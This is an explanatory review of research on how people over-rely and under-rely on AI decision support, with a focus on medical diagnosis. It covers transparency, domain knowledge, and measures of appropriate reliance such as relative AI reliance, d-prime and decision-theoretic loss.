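# Over-reliance and under-reliance on AI decision support: the roles of transparency and domain knowledge

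## The two ways of misusing AI advice

AI decision support is software that gives a recommendation, score or prediction to a person, who makes the final decision. Clinicians use it for diagnosis and prognosis, and judges may consult an AI risk score when they rule on bail. According to *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023), the human expert in such high-stakes work can override the system and is responsible for the decision. People misuse the advice when they accept it although it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it although it is right (under-reliance).

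### A doctor and a chest X-ray

A doctor may read a chest X-ray with the help of AI software that flags abnormalities such as nodules, fluid in or around the lung, and air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, a 2026 study, compared one such program with two general radiologists who had less than a year of experience. The program had higher sensitivity (it caught more of the real abnormalities), but the radiologists had higher specificity (they raised fewer false alarms). A doctor who always deferred to the program would repeat its false alarms, and one who never did would miss abnormalities that it had caught. The doctor therefore has to decide for each X-ray whether to follow the program, and each decision has one of four outcomes.

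| | The doctor accepts the AI reading | The doctor rejects the AI reading |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reading is right | Appropriate reliance: a real nodule gets treated | Under-reliance: the doctor dismisses a real nodule |
| The AI reading is wrong | Over-reliance: a healthy patient goes for a biopsy, or a sick one goes home | Appropriate reliance: the doctor overrules the error |

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. A doctor who accepts everything, or rejects everything, can do only one of these. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition that requires a person both to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. The second requirement is easy to overlook, but a doctor may suspect that the AI's reading is wrong and sign it off anyway.

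Researchers can test for both mistakes in one experiment. In *Do as AI say*, published in 2021, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine each looked at eight chest X-rays, with a short case history and a piece of diagnostic advice for each. The advice was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two, so every participant could reject accurate advice or follow inaccurate advice.

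In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection, the same radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI results. Without AI, they missed 2.7% of the abnormalities. When the AI wrongly reported an abnormal film as normal, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on the study condition. Their false-alarm rate rose from 51.4% without AI to between 80.5% and 86.0% when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality. The 51.4% starting rate is very high, which suggests that the films were hard or the readers cautious. The study is therefore better evidence that wrong advice misleads radiologists than of how often it would do so in an ordinary clinic.

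Under-reliance appears in a 2026 study of ear images, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. Otology professors and residents diagnosed each image on their own, then saw an AI recommendation and gave a final diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the recommendation in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the recommendation in 395 of those and were right in 379, which leaves 16 cases of over-reliance. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33 and wrong in 71. Some of the recommendations in those 71 may also have been wrong, so at most 71 of the rejections were under-reliance. In another 33 assessments, clinicians switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing an AI recommendation that matched the correct one. Overall, after seeing the advice, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses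 to wrong ones.

Over-reliance is nonetheless the more frequent error across experiments, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). How often each error occurs in a given study depends partly on the system's accuracy. If the advice is nearly always right, as it was when the ear clinicians accepted it over their own first diagnosis, people have few chances to accept a bad recommendation.

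### Telling advice apart, and accepting more or less of it

How often a person accepts wrong advice or rejects right advice depends on their discrimination and their acceptance threshold. Discrimination is the ability to tell right advice from wrong. The acceptance threshold is how readily the person accepts advice, whether it is right or wrong.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the AI reads 100 films and gets 80 right, and a doctor accepts 90% of its readings without being able to tell which are right. She rejects 8 right readings and accepts 18 wrong ones. After a talk about the dangers of AI, she accepts only half the readings, still unable to tell which are right. She now accepts 10 wrong readings but rejects 40 right ones. The talk changed her threshold for accepting readings without improving her discrimination between right and wrong ones. If she instead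 learns to spot some of the errors, and accepts 90% of the right readings and 40% of the wrong ones, she rejects 8 right readings and accepts 8 wrong ones.

An intervention that only makes people warier of AI advice reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, and one that only makes them more willing to follow it does the reverse. To reduce both, people have to get better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Studies that report only over-reliance can easily miss this trade-off, because a participant who ignores the system altogether will score perfectly.

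Research usually aims for complementary performance, in which the person and the system together decide better than either does alone. In the invented example, the AI alone is right on 80 films. If each film is either normal or abnormal, so that rejecting a wrong reading gives the right answer, the first doctor is right on 74 films and the wary one on 50. Only the discriminating doctor, who is right on 84, does better than the AI alone.

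Even a sensible user will sometimes follow wrong advice or reject correct advice. If a system is nearly always right and the doctor has no sign that this reading is an exception, following it is reasonable, though it will occasionally be a mistake. For this reason, *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which depends on how the case turned out, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the user's strategy was sound, and prefers the second. The four-outcome table grades by outcome, as do most definitions in use, probably because an experimenter can observe an outcome much more easily than a strategy.

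### Misuse and disuse of automation

Both mistakes were named before modern AI. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Parasuraman and Riley pointed out that abuse can lead to misuse and disuse, so on their account users are not always to blame for accepting or rejecting the wrong things.

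*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes cases of both over-reliance and under-reliance. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefit.

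They recommended that trust match what the automation can do, which they called calibration. People whose trust exceeds the system's capability tend to misuse it, and people whose trust falls short tend towards disuse. They also asked for resolution, meaning that trust should rise and fall appreciably as capability does, and for specificity, meaning that trust should attach to particular functions and moments as well as to the system as a whole. The difference between calibration and these two properties is close to the difference between threshold and discrimination. A doctor who knows that the software is right on 80% of films has well-calibrated trust in the system overall, but she can't tell from that figure which films are in the other 20%.

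### Attitudes and tendencies behind the behaviour

Lee and See define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person does. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by whether the person followed the advice, for which there are several formulas. The two terms get mixed up in the literature. For example, *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) calls the two mistakes overtrust and undertrust but defines both by what the user accepts or rejects.

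Users' trust in a system does not always match their reliance on it. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who uses COMPAS, a system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The judge may distrust it after a bad experience and still base the sentence on its score, because there is no alternative or because it is convenient to pass on the responsibility. *Show me the evidence* (2026) lists plain error and the wish to avoid responsibility, alongside too much trust, as possible sources of over-reliance. Lee and See report an experiment on automation failures in which people who had scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of the failures, against 18.7% for those who had scored low, the opposite of what their scores would suggest. A study that finds that some feature of a system raised users' trust therefore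 does not show how the feature affected their decisions.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated suggestions over one's own judgement, even when more accurate information contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) recounts that researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical decision support. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong suggestion without checking it, as when a doctor orders a biopsy for a shadow that the software has misread. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system raised no alarm.

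Automation bias differs from over-reliance in being a disposition rather than an outcome. A radiologist with no such bias may look at the film carefully, misread it in the same way as the software, and accept the wrong reading. In the four-outcome table, this counts as over-reliance even though the software may not have influenced her. Some researchers avoid the problem by asking for the person's own answer before showing the advice and counting only the cases where the two differ.

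Under-reliance is related to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from a machine that one would accept from a person. However, a doctor who dismisses correct advice regardless of its source is under-relying on it without showing algorithm aversion. To show aversion, researchers need to compare how people respond to the two sources. *Do as AI say* made this comparison by labeling the advice as coming from an AI system for some participants and from an experienced radiologist for others.

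People do not consistently show either tendency. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (2026) collects findings that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, but also findings of algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer the algorithm's recommendation to human judgement. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, similarly concludes that people may underuse beneficial AI and may also over-rely on deficient AI.

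### Transparency and domain knowledge

Transparency is the information that a system gives about its own advice. The doctor might learn how often the software is right on films like this one (its reliability), how sure it is about this film (its confidence), or which patch of the lung led to the reading (a reason). An explanation is transparency that gives reasons for a particular recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that a system describe its intended use, limitations, uncertainty and evidence, so that a clinician can decide whether to trust, verify or reject it. The same review cautions that an explanation must also be accurate, and that common methods can make a system seem more interpretable than it is. "High transparency" could therefore mean a lot of information or information that helps the doctor catch a wrong reading, and a crowded screen may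 provide only the first.

Domain knowledge is what the user knows about the subject of the decision. For the chest X-ray, this means anatomy, disease, how illness looks on film, and the patient's history. It is distinct from knowledge of AI, since an experienced radiologist may not know how a neural network works. Experiments often have to use a stand-in for domain knowledge, such as profession or years of practice. *Do as AI say* treated radiologists as having high expertise and internal and emergency medicine physicians as having less, because the latter often review chest X-rays but have less training in it. Both groups knew far more than the general public, so "low" domain knowledge in one study may be "high" in another.

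### The proposal

A common proposal is that high transparency combined with domain knowledge is the most effective remedy for both over-reliance and under-reliance. Transparency gives users something to check, and domain knowledge allows them to check it. If the software highlights a rib as the reason for reporting a nodule, a radiologist can see the error, whereas a layperson may find the highlighted patch convincing. *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar claim in its title, but a narrower one, because uncertainty information is only one form of transparency.

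The first of the proposal's two claims is that knowledgeable users of a transparent system accept wrong advice less often and also reject correct advice less often. There is reason to doubt that this holds for every kind of transparency. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026) cites evidence that richer explanations can increase trust and over-reliance even when the explanations are incorrect. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (2024) reports that the effect of explanations depends on the user's expertise, which is consistent with the idea that transparency and domain knowledge depend on each other to work.

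The second claim, that the pair works better than anything else, is much stronger. An experiment that compares a transparent system with an opaque one cannot establish it, because the claim also covers every other remedy. One alternative is to require users to form their own judgement before they see the advice. Another is to target users' engagement with the task. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies and concluded that this is the most feasible and effective place to intervene, and that explanations are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias.

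## How appropriate reliance is measured

To test whether transparency and domain knowledge reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, an experiment has to measure both. Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute because, as Spillner and colleagues found, reported trust correlates only weakly with reliance. Researchers therefore look at people's decisions. The simplest measures are how often people agree with the AI and how often their final decisions are right, but both can mislead.

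### Agreement rate and final accuracy

Suppose three users each decide the same 100 yes/no cases with the help of an AI that is right in 80 of them. Because each case has only two possible answers, a user who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Agreement with the AI | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 72 (90%) | 12 (60%) | 84 | 80 |
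| User B | 76 (95%) | 15 (75%) | 91 | 81 |
| User C | 76 (95%) | 8 (40%) | 84 | 88 |

Users A and C agree with the AI equally often, but C makes eight more correct decisions. The agreement rate doesn't show this difference because it counts accepted errors and accepted correct answers the same. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues found a similar pattern in four studies of medical diagnosis covering 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied significantly.

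B scores slightly higher than A on final accuracy, although B accepts three more wrong recommendations. The AI is right four times as often as it is wrong here, so B gains four cases by accepting more of the right advice and loses only three by accepting more of the wrong advice. If the AI were right in only 50 cases and both users still accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates, A would score 65 and B 60. An experimenter could therefore reverse the ranking just by choosing a less accurate AI. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues warn that an intervention can raise accuracy just by getting people to accept more advice.

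### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Counting accepted right advice and accepted wrong advice separately helps, but some of that advice will only have confirmed what the person already thought. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask for one answer before the advice and another after it, and calculate two ratios from the cases where the first answer and the advice differ:

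Relative AI reliance = cases where the user switches to the right answer ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance = cases where the user keeps the right answer ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

Low relative AI reliance means under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance means over-reliance. Suppose a doctor reads 100 films. In 25, her first reading is wrong and the AI's is right. She switches to the AI's reading in 15 of these, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. In another 10, her first reading is right and the AI's is wrong. She keeps her reading in 7 of these, so her relative self-reliance is 70%. If she keeps her reading wherever she and the AI agreed, she finishes with 12 more correct readings than she would have had alone (15 gained, 3 lost). She still has 3 fewer than the AI alone, because she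 corrected 7 of its errors but rejected 10 of its correct readings.

A person improves on the AI only if they overrule wrong advice more often than they reject right advice. Whether they do depends on the two ratios and on how often each kind of disagreement occurs, so good ratios don't guarantee complementary performance.

Schemmer and colleagues tried out the ratios in an online experiment with 200 crowd workers, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was right on half of the reviews, by design. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance hardly differed (71.9% without and 69.5% with), and final accuracy did not differ significantly (53.9% and 56.3%).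 Final accuracy alone would not have shown the apparent reduction in under-reliance.

Without the highlighting, people whose first answer was contradicted switched about as often when the advice was right (29.6% of the time) as when it was wrong (28.1%). They mostly stuck to their first answer either way, which suggests they were not good at recognising wrong advice, though Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% of cases where they resisted it as a sign that they could do so fairly well. With the highlighting, people switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, so they were telling the two apart a little. The difficulty of the task may partly explain these results, since people do only slightly better than chance at spotting these fake reviews.

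The ratios leave out every case where a person's first answer matches the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. People usually keep their answer when the AI agrees, but in the 2026 study of ear images, clinicians gave up 33 correct diagnoses that the AI had agreed with. Their relative AI reliance was very high, at least 84%, but neither ratio would count those 33 cases.

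Asking people for a first answer may also change how they behave. Once they have committed to an answer, they have already thought about the case and may be reluctant to change their minds. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered relative AI reliance in their own experiment. At work, people often see the case and the advice together, so *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* deals with decisions of that kind.

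### Discrimination and acceptance threshold

Users A and B differ in how much advice they accept, while A and C differ in how well they choose it. Signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise, offers a way to measure the two separately. Applied to advice, it assumes that each recommendation gives the user an impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations seem sounder on average, but some wrong ones seem sound and some right ones seem doubtful. The user accepts any recommendation that seems sound enough to pass a threshold. Lowering the threshold leads the user to accept more right advice and more wrong advice.

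D-prime (written d′) measures discrimination. It is the distance between the average impression that right advice makes and the average impression that wrong advice makes, in standard deviations. The calculation needs only the two acceptance rates:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 40% becomes −0.25. A user who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d-prime of zero.

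For user A, d-prime is 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.0. For user B, it is 1.64 − 0.67, which is also about 1.0. B is no better than A at telling right advice from wrong, but has a lower threshold for accepting it. For user C, d-prime is 1.64 + 0.25, or about 1.9. C accepts the same number of recommendations as A but is much better at choosing which ones to accept.

B's habits are close to the best possible for someone with B's discrimination. With a d-prime of 1.0 and an AI that is right 80% of the time, a user makes the most correct decisions by accepting about 97% of right advice and 81% of wrong advice, which gives a final accuracy of just over 81%. When the AI is good and the user can't judge its advice very well, the most accurate policy is to accept nearly everything, including most of the errors.

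Changing the threshold alone reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so only better discrimination can reduce both at once. Better discrimination won't always reduce both, because the threshold may move too. A doctor who learns to spot the AI's errors but also becomes much more suspicious of it could reject more right advice than before.

*Beyond Recommender* (2024) reports such a trade-off. An AI acting as devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether its performance was high or low. An AI that gave its recommendation directly had the opposite effects. This would be expected if the two roles mainly changed people's thresholds.

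D-prime assumes that people's impressions of right and wrong advice both follow a bell curve with the same spread, which may not be true. It also has no finite value for someone who accepts all or none of the right advice, or all or none of the wrong advice. This will happen often in experiments like the 2021 chest X-ray study, where each participant saw only two pieces of wrong advice.

### How much people accept and how well they choose

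The framework in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* makes a similar separation without assumptions about impressions. It gives the final accuracy that is possible in a yes/no task for a given share of recommendations a person accepts.

Suppose an AI gives ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person accepts seven. If those are the seven right ones, all ten final decisions are right. If the person accepts one wrong recommendation in place of a right one, two decisions are wrong, and accuracy falls to 80%. A second swap lowers it to 60%, and a third to 40%. Accuracy can therefore range from 40% to 100% at the same acceptance rate. Someone who accepted seven at random would average 58%.

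Schoeffer and colleagues plot reliance on a graph, with the share of advice accepted on the horizontal axis and final accuracy on the vertical axis. The possible results fill a tilted rectangle. For the same share of advice accepted, a higher point means the person chose better which advice to accept. A line through the rectangle marks the average result for someone who can't tell right advice from wrong.

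A person who rejects too much of an AI's advice therefore can't outperform the AI, however well they choose what to reject. They can outperform it only if the share of its advice they accept is greater than twice its accuracy minus 100%. That threshold is 40% for an AI that is right 70% of the time and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time. A doctor who overrules a 90%-accurate system on a quarter of her films accepts only 75% of its advice, so she will do worse than the system alone.

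The graph also shows that two people with the same accuracy can rely on the AI very differently. With the 70%-accurate AI, a person who accepts all ten recommendations gets seven decisions right. A person who accepts only four, all of them right, and rejects the other six also gets seven right, because they catch all three of the AI's errors but reject three right recommendations. The first person needs to start checking the advice, and the second needs to accept more of it.

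Schoeffer and colleagues suggest treating over-reliance as accepting a larger share of advice than the share that is right, and under-reliance as accepting a smaller share. This compares totals, so it can conflict with the case-by-case definition. The person who accepted seven recommendations and scored 40% has the "correct" acceptance rate, although they accepted three wrong recommendations and rejected three right ones. The rate is useful for describing a person's general tendency, but a correct rate doesn't mean their reliance was appropriate.

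### What each failing costs

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure how much a person loses by relying on the AI too much or too little, and how much by relying on it in the wrong cases. They treat the decision as a choice between the person's own answer and the AI's, and define reliance as how often the person chooses the AI's when the two differ. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how likely each answer is to be right.

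Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 50 films. The AI is right about 27 of the 30 sharp films but only 8 of the 20 blurred ones, and the doctor is right about the other 12 blurred films. Always following the AI would give 35 correct readings. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the sharp films and the doctor on the blurred ones and gets 39, so choosing well when to follow the AI adds at most four correct readings.

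The doctor follows the AI on 40 films, 28 sharp and 12 blurred, and can't tell which films within each group it has misread. She gets 35 right on average, no more than if she had always followed it. Anyone following the AI 40 times would do best to follow it on all 30 sharp films and 10 blurred ones, which gives 37 right on average. Her reliance loss, from following the AI too often, is the difference between the 39 she could have averaged and 37, or two readings. Her discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong films, is the difference between 37 and 35, also two readings. Each loss is half of the four readings she could have gained.

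Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments in this way. In one, by Bansal and colleagues in 2021, crowd workers answered questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people accepted the AI's answers too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from misjudging which answers to accept, so a warning to trust the AI less would have addressed only the smaller problem.

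The second experiment, by Lai and Tan in 2019, used the same kind of hotel-review task as Schemmer and colleagues. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker would gain very little from the participants' answers. A study like this has almost no chance of finding complementary performance, regardless of what information the system discloses.

In the third study, by Fogliato and colleagues in 2021, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who predicted before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw it from the start. This is some evidence that asking for a first answer, as Schemmer's ratios require, affects the behaviour that the ratios are meant to measure.

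The ideal decision-maker in these reanalyses is probably too good, because Guo and colleagues treated the collected data as the full truth about how often each source is right. If a combination of case and answers appears only once in the data, the ideal decision-maker in effect knows the outcome, which no real person could. This exaggerates what people could have gained by choosing better. Guo and colleagues also ran a version that grouped similar cases, and it supported the same conclusions.

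Their framework also assumes that the person picks one of two answers. When the answer is a number, people can settle between their own estimate and the AI's, so researchers often use the weight of advice, which is the distance the person moved from their first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the AI's. If a doctor puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 30%, the weight of advice is 0.25. Like the agreement rate, this measure doesn't show whether she was right to change her estimate.

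### Inconsistent definitions

Researchers have not settled on one measure. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, most of them published between 2023 and 2025, and found three views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final decision. Ten took the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. Two took the dominance view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm. The same behaviour can be labelled quite differently depending on the view.

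| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |

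The second row is the most confusing because, under the dominance view, switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is a kind of over-reliance, even though it is the desired outcome. The first row matters more in practice. Under the traditional view, but not Schemmer's, a doctor over-relies by accepting AI advice that misses a nodule the doctor would have missed anyway. A study that uses the traditional view can therefore report a higher rate of over-reliance than one that uses Schemmer's, even if people behaved identically in both. Comparing rates between studies is safe only after checking how each study calculated them.

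The studies also reported different measures. Sixteen gave final accuracy, 13 gave a rate of over-reliance and only 8 gave a rate of under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis conclude that the field has somewhat neglected under-reliance, even though ten studies gave relative AI reliance, which captures it.

Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and nearly half gave participants tasks unrelated to their expertise. These measures have therefore rarely been used with people who know the domain, the users the proposal is about.

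### Judging a decision after the fact

All the measures that count accepting wrong advice as a mistake can be criticized because the person may have had no way of knowing it was wrong. In the example of the 50 films, the ideal decision-maker makes the best choices possible with the information available but still makes 11 mistakes, accepting 3 wrong readings and rejecting 8 right ones. Schemmer and colleagues partly agree. They write that if an AI's errors follow no pattern, nobody can detect them, and the sensible policy is to follow the AI always or never, depending on whether it is better than the person on average. A doctor who sensibly always followed such an AI would have a relative self-reliance of zero.

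Guo and colleagues answer the objection by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who has only the information that the person had, so the 11 unavoidable mistakes don't count against anyone. This measure is more defensible in principle, and it is close to the strategy-graded reliance of *In Search of Verifiability*. But it is harder to use, because the researcher has to estimate how likely the AI was to be right given everything the person could see, and that estimate will be rough with a few dozen unusual cases.

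Counting outcomes is enough to compare two versions of a system, even though it can't show that a particular doctor was careless. If an experiment gives two randomly chosen groups the same cases and the same advice, both groups see the same misleading recommendations. If one group accepts fewer of them, and the difference is too large to be chance, whatever the experimenter changed between the groups must have helped.

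The system's disclosures also affect what a user could have known. A doctor who accepts a wrong reading without checking it has less excuse if the software marked the reading as uncertain.

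## Why people accept wrong advice and reject right advice

A doctor who accepts software's wrong reading of an X-ray may not have known how often the software errs. She may also have been in a hurry, found the X-ray too hard to judge herself, or preferred to leave the decision to the software. Transparency can directly provide missing information about the advice, but not time, skill or motivation, so how much it can help depends on what causes the mistakes.

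### Seeing the AI's answer first

People's judgements tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Many systems show their recommendation next to the case, so users see it before they form an opinion.

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such a display leads people to choose a wrong answer. In June 2023, 200 online participants read short biographies and picked each person's profession from five options. The study focused on 14 biographies that the AI had got wrong. Each participant first classified nine of these alone, then classified the other five with the AI's prediction shown above the text, along with 14 biographies that the AI had got right. Participants didn't know how many of the predictions were right. The researchers could then compare how often people chose the AI's wrong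 answer with and without seeing it.

Some of the AI's errors were obvious. For example, it classified a woman as a professor when her biography said she began her teaching career at an elementary school. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that on biographies this easy, a typical participant chose the AI's wrong answer about 4% of the time when working alone and about 21% of the time when shown that answer.

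Anchoring would produce this result, but so would deferring to the AI or skimming the text because an answer was already there. To isolate anchoring, an experiment has to vary when people see the advice. The re-arrest study did this, and reliance loss was lower when people answered before seeing the advice. However, people can also anchor on their own first answer, as Schemmer and colleagues suspected their participants did, so the order may only determine whether accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice is the more common mistake.

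### Hard cases

Zhang and colleagues also measured each biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it when they had no AI. The table shows the share of participants without an explanation who chose the AI's wrong answer, again as estimated by the model.

| Biographies | Without the AI | With the AI's wrong answer on the screen | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (3) | 4% | 21% | 17 points |
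| Medium (8) | 26% | 48% | 22 points |
| Hard (3) | 52% | 74% | 22 points |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-reliance increases strongly with difficulty. Wrong answers do rise from 21% to 74%, but most of that rise also occurs without the AI. On the hard biographies, about half of the participants would have chosen the wrong answer without the AI's advice. One of these biographies was about a woman who had founded a centre where children overcome learning difficulties, partly through movement. The correct answer was teacher, but the AI's answer, psychologist, is a reasonable guess.

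The AI's own influence was therefore only slightly stronger on the harder biographies, and the estimates for easy and hard biographies are based on just three each. It is safer to conclude that people accept more wrong advice on hard cases because they are less able to see that it is wrong. Telling them that the AI sometimes makes mistakes would not help them much with the movement therapist's biography.

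People may also use advice more when they doubt themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied more on an AI for cases unlike its training data, because they thought they did worse on those cases themselves. This is risky because an AI is often less accurate on unfamiliar cases too.

### The "AI" label

Some people follow advice because an AI produced it. *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) tested this with a game played for money. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner, 2023) had set out the design. One player can keep a sum of money or hand all of it to a partner. If the player hands it over, the sum triples, and the partner either keeps everything or returns half, which leaves the player with nothing or one and a half times the original sum. Handing it over gains the player money on average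 only if the chance of the partner returning half is above two-thirds.

The partner's past decisions help the player predict what the partner will do. In one round, the researchers also give the player advice based on those decisions and present it as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Another group plays without advice, which shows how people interpret the same history by themselves. Because players receive advice only once, they have no experience of it that would justify preferring it to their own judgement.

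Klingbeil and colleagues found that merely knowing that an AI had generated the advice led people to over-rely on it. They followed it even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment, which often led to worse outcomes for themselves and others.

The label effect may not be robust. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), a thesis, used a simplified online version of the game in which half of the advice came from ChatGPT and half from another participant. People took advice from both about equally often, and time pressure made no significant difference either. The thesis changed the original design in several ways, so its results do not refute the effect.

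If the label has an effect, it probably works through what people expect of AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying. With help from a poor AI adviser whose quality they didn't know, they detected the truth less often than they could on their own, partly because they had high expectations of AI. Their performance recovered once they learned how good the adviser was. Transparency can address this kind of over-reliance, which comes from a lack of information.

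### Seeing the system err

High expectations can also lead to disappointment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) describe how, as a result, people give too much weight to a better algorithm's errors and rely on a worse human alternative. An error is a good reason to stop using a system only if it suggests that the alternative would do better.

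Early errors seem to make people especially reluctant to use an algorithm's advice. In *Dynamics of reliance on algorithmic advice*, Ortner and Velthuis (2024) had people play rock–paper–scissors with an algorithm's help. Participants often used its recommendations too little, especially if it had made errors early on, and used them more if it had started well, although a few rounds of such a game are weak evidence of how good an algorithm is.

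The kind of error also matters. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought an AI was less accurate when it got easy cases wrong than when it got difficult ones wrong. A doctor who sees the software miss an obvious nodule may reasonably wonder what else it misses. But the films that are hard for a doctor aren't necessarily hard for software, so one such miss may be very weak evidence about its accuracy on the rest.

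### Errors in another task

Erlei and colleagues found that people also judge a system in one task by its errors in another. They asked 611 online participants in the US and UK to predict how much water two imaginary crops needed, given the sunshine, temperature and wind. For the easy crop, participants received a helpful tip to ignore the temperature and look mainly at the wind. For the hard crop, they had to work out the pattern themselves.

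Participants first saw how an AI had done on each crop in 20 past rounds, then made ten practice predictions with feedback. In the ten rounds that counted for money, they chose for each crop whether to use their own prediction or the AI's, without seeing the AI's prediction first. Reliance here therefore means delegating a decision, which differs slightly from accepting advice.

Some groups had an AI that made the best possible predictions for both crops. On the easy crop, it was off by about 2.5 units on average, while participants were off by 8 to 9. Nearly everyone should have used it every time, but participants used it for only about half of their predictions for that crop.

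Other groups had an AI that was just as good on the easy crop but made large systematic errors on the hard one, and they used it even less on the easy crop. Erlei and colleagues ran the comparison twice, with two kinds of random variation in the crops' water needs. These groups used the AI on the easy crop 35% of the time instead of 46% in one version, and 41% instead of 52% in the other. Similarly, a radiologist who sees software fail on rare diseases might stop using it for common ones, where it is good.

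The effect in the opposite direction was less consistent. When the AI made systematic errors on the easy crop, its use on the hard crop rose from 71% to 82% in one version, which surprised the researchers. In the other version it fell from 78% to 73%, a difference that could easily be chance. Perhaps the AI's good predictions for the hard crop looked better beside its bad ones for the easy crop, since participants in the first version also reported more confidence in the hard-crop predictions.

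If a program is bad at one crop and its record on the other is unknown, it is probably reasonable to worry about the other. But these participants had seen both records. In one version, the AI's errors on the hard crop didn't significantly change participants' estimates of its accuracy on the easy one, and they still used it less.

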